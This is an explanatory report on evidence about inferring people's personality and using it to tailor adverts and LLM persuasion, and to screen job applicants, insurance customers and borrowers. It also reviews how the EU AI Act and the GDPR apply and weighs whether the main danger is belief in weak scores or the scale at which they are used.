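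How well an advert is written may matter more than how closely it matches the reader's personality. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to choose between adverts by AI and adverts by human experts, all aimed at openness or neuroticism. The AI's adverts won 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. In a second study, the adverts used general techniques such as appeals to authority, and the AI's won 59.1% of the time. Neither result shows how much matching an advert to personality adds.

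Experiments that personalise using other information have mostly found small gains or none. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the person's age, sex, education and politics. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with the details than without them (*p* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, reported that a calculation error had produced that *p*-value and that the correct one was 0.07. The estimated advantage is still large, at 49% higher odds, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 128%.

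*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise answer from a much larger set of experiments, in which 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average change of opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic prompt. In some versions the models had the person's opinion on the issue and their reasons for it, which should be more useful than a guess about their extraversion.

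An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for GPT-4's personalised messages over its generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that this does not prove personalisation ineffective, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it. Reviews of the field can't yet settle whether personalisation works, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used it.

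People may also like a personalised conversation without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the personality and emotional language of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect what people decided to give.

Outside a survey, a persuader also needs a chance to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after one openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added prompts to discuss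 economics, 40% of those assigned to the covert version never saw basic income mentioned. The study did not match arguments to personality, but a chatbot that did would also have few chances to raise the subject.

### What changes when the trait is only a guess?

Most of these experiments used information that people had given about themselves.

| Experiment | Message fitted to | Where the information came from |
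|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2017) | Extraversion, openness | One Facebook like |
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Big Five, values, politics | Questionnaires |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness, neuroticism | Questionnaire |
| Salvi and colleagues | Age, sex, education, politics and similar details | Participants' answers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, demographics | Participants' answers |

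In the 2024 experiment on Rome and trainers, the researchers had measured people's traits six to nine months earlier, and those scores correlated at 0.88 on average with scores from a new questionnaire. An advertiser working from behavioural data would know far less about people's traits. In one of the iPhone experiments, extraversion correlated with a preference for the extraverted advert at roughly 0.29, after allowing for other traits and demographics. If the advertiser used predictions that correlate with extraversion at 0.40, as the Facebook models' did, the correlation with preference would fall to about 0.29 × 0.40 = 0.12. With predictions from bank records, which correlate with extraversion at about 0.15, it would fall to about 0.04.

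This calculation assumes that the prediction errors are unrelated to how people respond to the adverts. That might not be true, since a like can directly reveal someone's taste. Still, an experiment with 200 people would fail to detect a correlation of 0.12 more often than not. A successful experiment with questionnaire scores is therefore weak evidence about how well the same messages would work with inferred traits.

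Wrong guesses can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared cancer charity appeals matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity with generic appeals and with appeals written for somebody quite different. One of its two experiments found a benefit from matching, and the other found a penalty for mismatching. But the mismatches were extreme. For example, an older, religious, conservative man would get an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. An advertiser guessing at a single trait would make such large mistakes less often.

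### Can employers trust personality scores from hiring tools?

A job applicant has more to lose from a wrong guess about their personality than someone who sees an unsuitable advert. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, that inferred personality from CVs and online profiles. The researchers gave the tools the same person's information in different forms and checked whether the scores stayed the same, which they could do without knowing anyone's true personality.

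Crystal frequently gave the same CV different personality scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. When Humantic AI linked applicants to other data about them, the link was often wrong. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool could count as a valid test. A score that changes with the file format partly reflects the format, though stable scores would not have proved the tools accurate either.

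Video tools can have the same problem. In *Objective or Biased* (2021), the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the company Retorio that estimated the Big Five from short videos. An actress got different results when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to a video's background also changed the scores.

These tests are several years old and don't show how the same products perform today. There is little public evidence about current tools. Since 2023, New York City has required independent audits of many automated hiring tools, but the required calculations only compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that gave everyone a random score would look fair. The study of a hiring chatbot in Serbia and Montenegro, described earlier, is more informative because it checked the scores against real-world outcomes. The scores did not significantly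 predict those outcomes.

Employers also no longer need a specialised product, since a recruiter can paste an applicant's posts into a general chatbot. That makes outside testing harder, because there may be no vendor to audit and no record that anyone asked for a score, and a rejected applicant would probably not be told about it.

### Do insurers and lenders use inferred personality?

In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer discounts to new drivers based on their Facebook activity. Its software would look for signs of traits linked to careful driving. Short, concrete sentences would count in a driver's favour, for instance, while heavy use of exclamation marks might suggest overconfidence. Facebook blocked the scheme just before its launch, so there are no results to show whether it would have worked.

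Lenders with suitable behavioural records can often predict repayment directly, without first estimating an applicant's conscientiousness. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied customers of a German online shop who could pay after delivery. Simple details such as the customer's device and email provider predicted who would fail to pay about as well as a credit bureau's score did. Direct prediction may still harm applicants, but the remedy would have to address the credit model rather than personality inference.

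### What does the law say?

Two bans in the EU's AI Act mention personality, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. The first prohibits social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. Rejecting tenants because an analysis of their playlists suggests they are anxious could fall under this ban.

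The second ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime when those predictions are based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", people could also dispute whether the ban covers systems that combine personality with other information.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social and economic situation. Neither ban prohibits inferring personality or matching adverts to it in itself. Because the second ban doesn't list personality, an advertiser who targets anxious people would break it only if their anxiety amounted to a disability or came with one of the other listed vulnerabilities.

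Hiring tools that evaluate candidates count as high-risk under the Act. So do systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, though not car insurance. Suppliers will have to document how these systems work, declare their accuracy and allow for human oversight, and employers will have to tell applicants when they use such hiring tools. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

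The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personality estimates. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that this can include opinions and assessments. People can therefore ask for a copy of the data, demand that a company correct mistakes, and object to some uses, including all direct marketing. Personality is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which includes health, political opinions and sexual orientation. But an estimate of neuroticism that a company uses as a sign of mental illness might count as health data.

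The right to correction is hard to apply to predictions. If Maria is not very conscientious, a file that describes her that way is wrong, but it would be accurate if it recorded only that a model predicted high conscientiousness, however bad the model is. The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI advises organisations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses instead of facts. This would at least warn whoever reads the file, though Maria might have trouble getting the guess removed.

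The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A company might try to avoid this by having a human sign off on every score. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells personality scores to employers.

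Since October 2025, the EU has required explicit consent to use personal data to target political adverts online, and has banned profiling based on specially protected data for this purpose. An operation like Kogan's, which collected data through people's friends, would find it very hard to meet those conditions.

### Is the main danger belief or scale?

One view is that weak inferences are dangerous mainly when people believe them. An employer who knew that a tool's scores depended on the file format, or barely related to job performance, would have little reason to buy it. SCL's staff had doubts that its marketing left out. On this view, independent tests and honest accuracy figures are the most useful protections, because they would stop buyers from treating a guess as a measurement.

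But advertisers can profit from weak inferences even when they know how weak they are. The beauty retailer could profit from showing "Stargate" fans adverts meant for introverts even if some of those fans were not introverts. Matz and colleagues argue that AI makes the potential influence "unprecedented", because people see hundreds of adverts a day and AI can now tailor each one to its reader at almost no cost.

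If matching ads to personality won a campaign five extra votes per 100,000 people, the same rate as the retailer's extra sales, reaching ten million people would bring in 500 votes, enough to decide a very close election. However, there's no evidence that matching affects votes as it seemed to affect sales, and it may not have caused the extra sales either. Rival campaigns can use the same method, which would cancel out some of the gain. The experiments on AI persuasion also suggest that a campaign would usually gain more from improving its arguments than from tailoring them.

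Scale is a stronger concern when someone uses personality estimates to choose whom to target, because this can work even if tailoring the message to personality adds nothing. Matz and colleagues give the example of an online casino that advertises to people with traits linked to problem gambling. Even a weak model would find more of these people than random selection would. The casino's own betting records would probably identify problem gamblers far better, but only among existing customers. Personality estimates would therefore be most useful for finding people who have not started gambling.

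In hiring, there is more reason to worry about employers believing the scores, because a weak score gives them almost no benefit and can lose an applicant a job. In advertising, we can't tell how large the danger is without an experiment that the published studies have not provided. It would use inferred traits, randomly assign people to matched, mismatched or ordinary adverts, and count what they buy. To reliably detect a difference as small as 15 purchases versus 10 per 100,000, each group would need nearly 800,000 people. A large platform could easily run this test, but it would have a conflict of interest because it sells the advertising.
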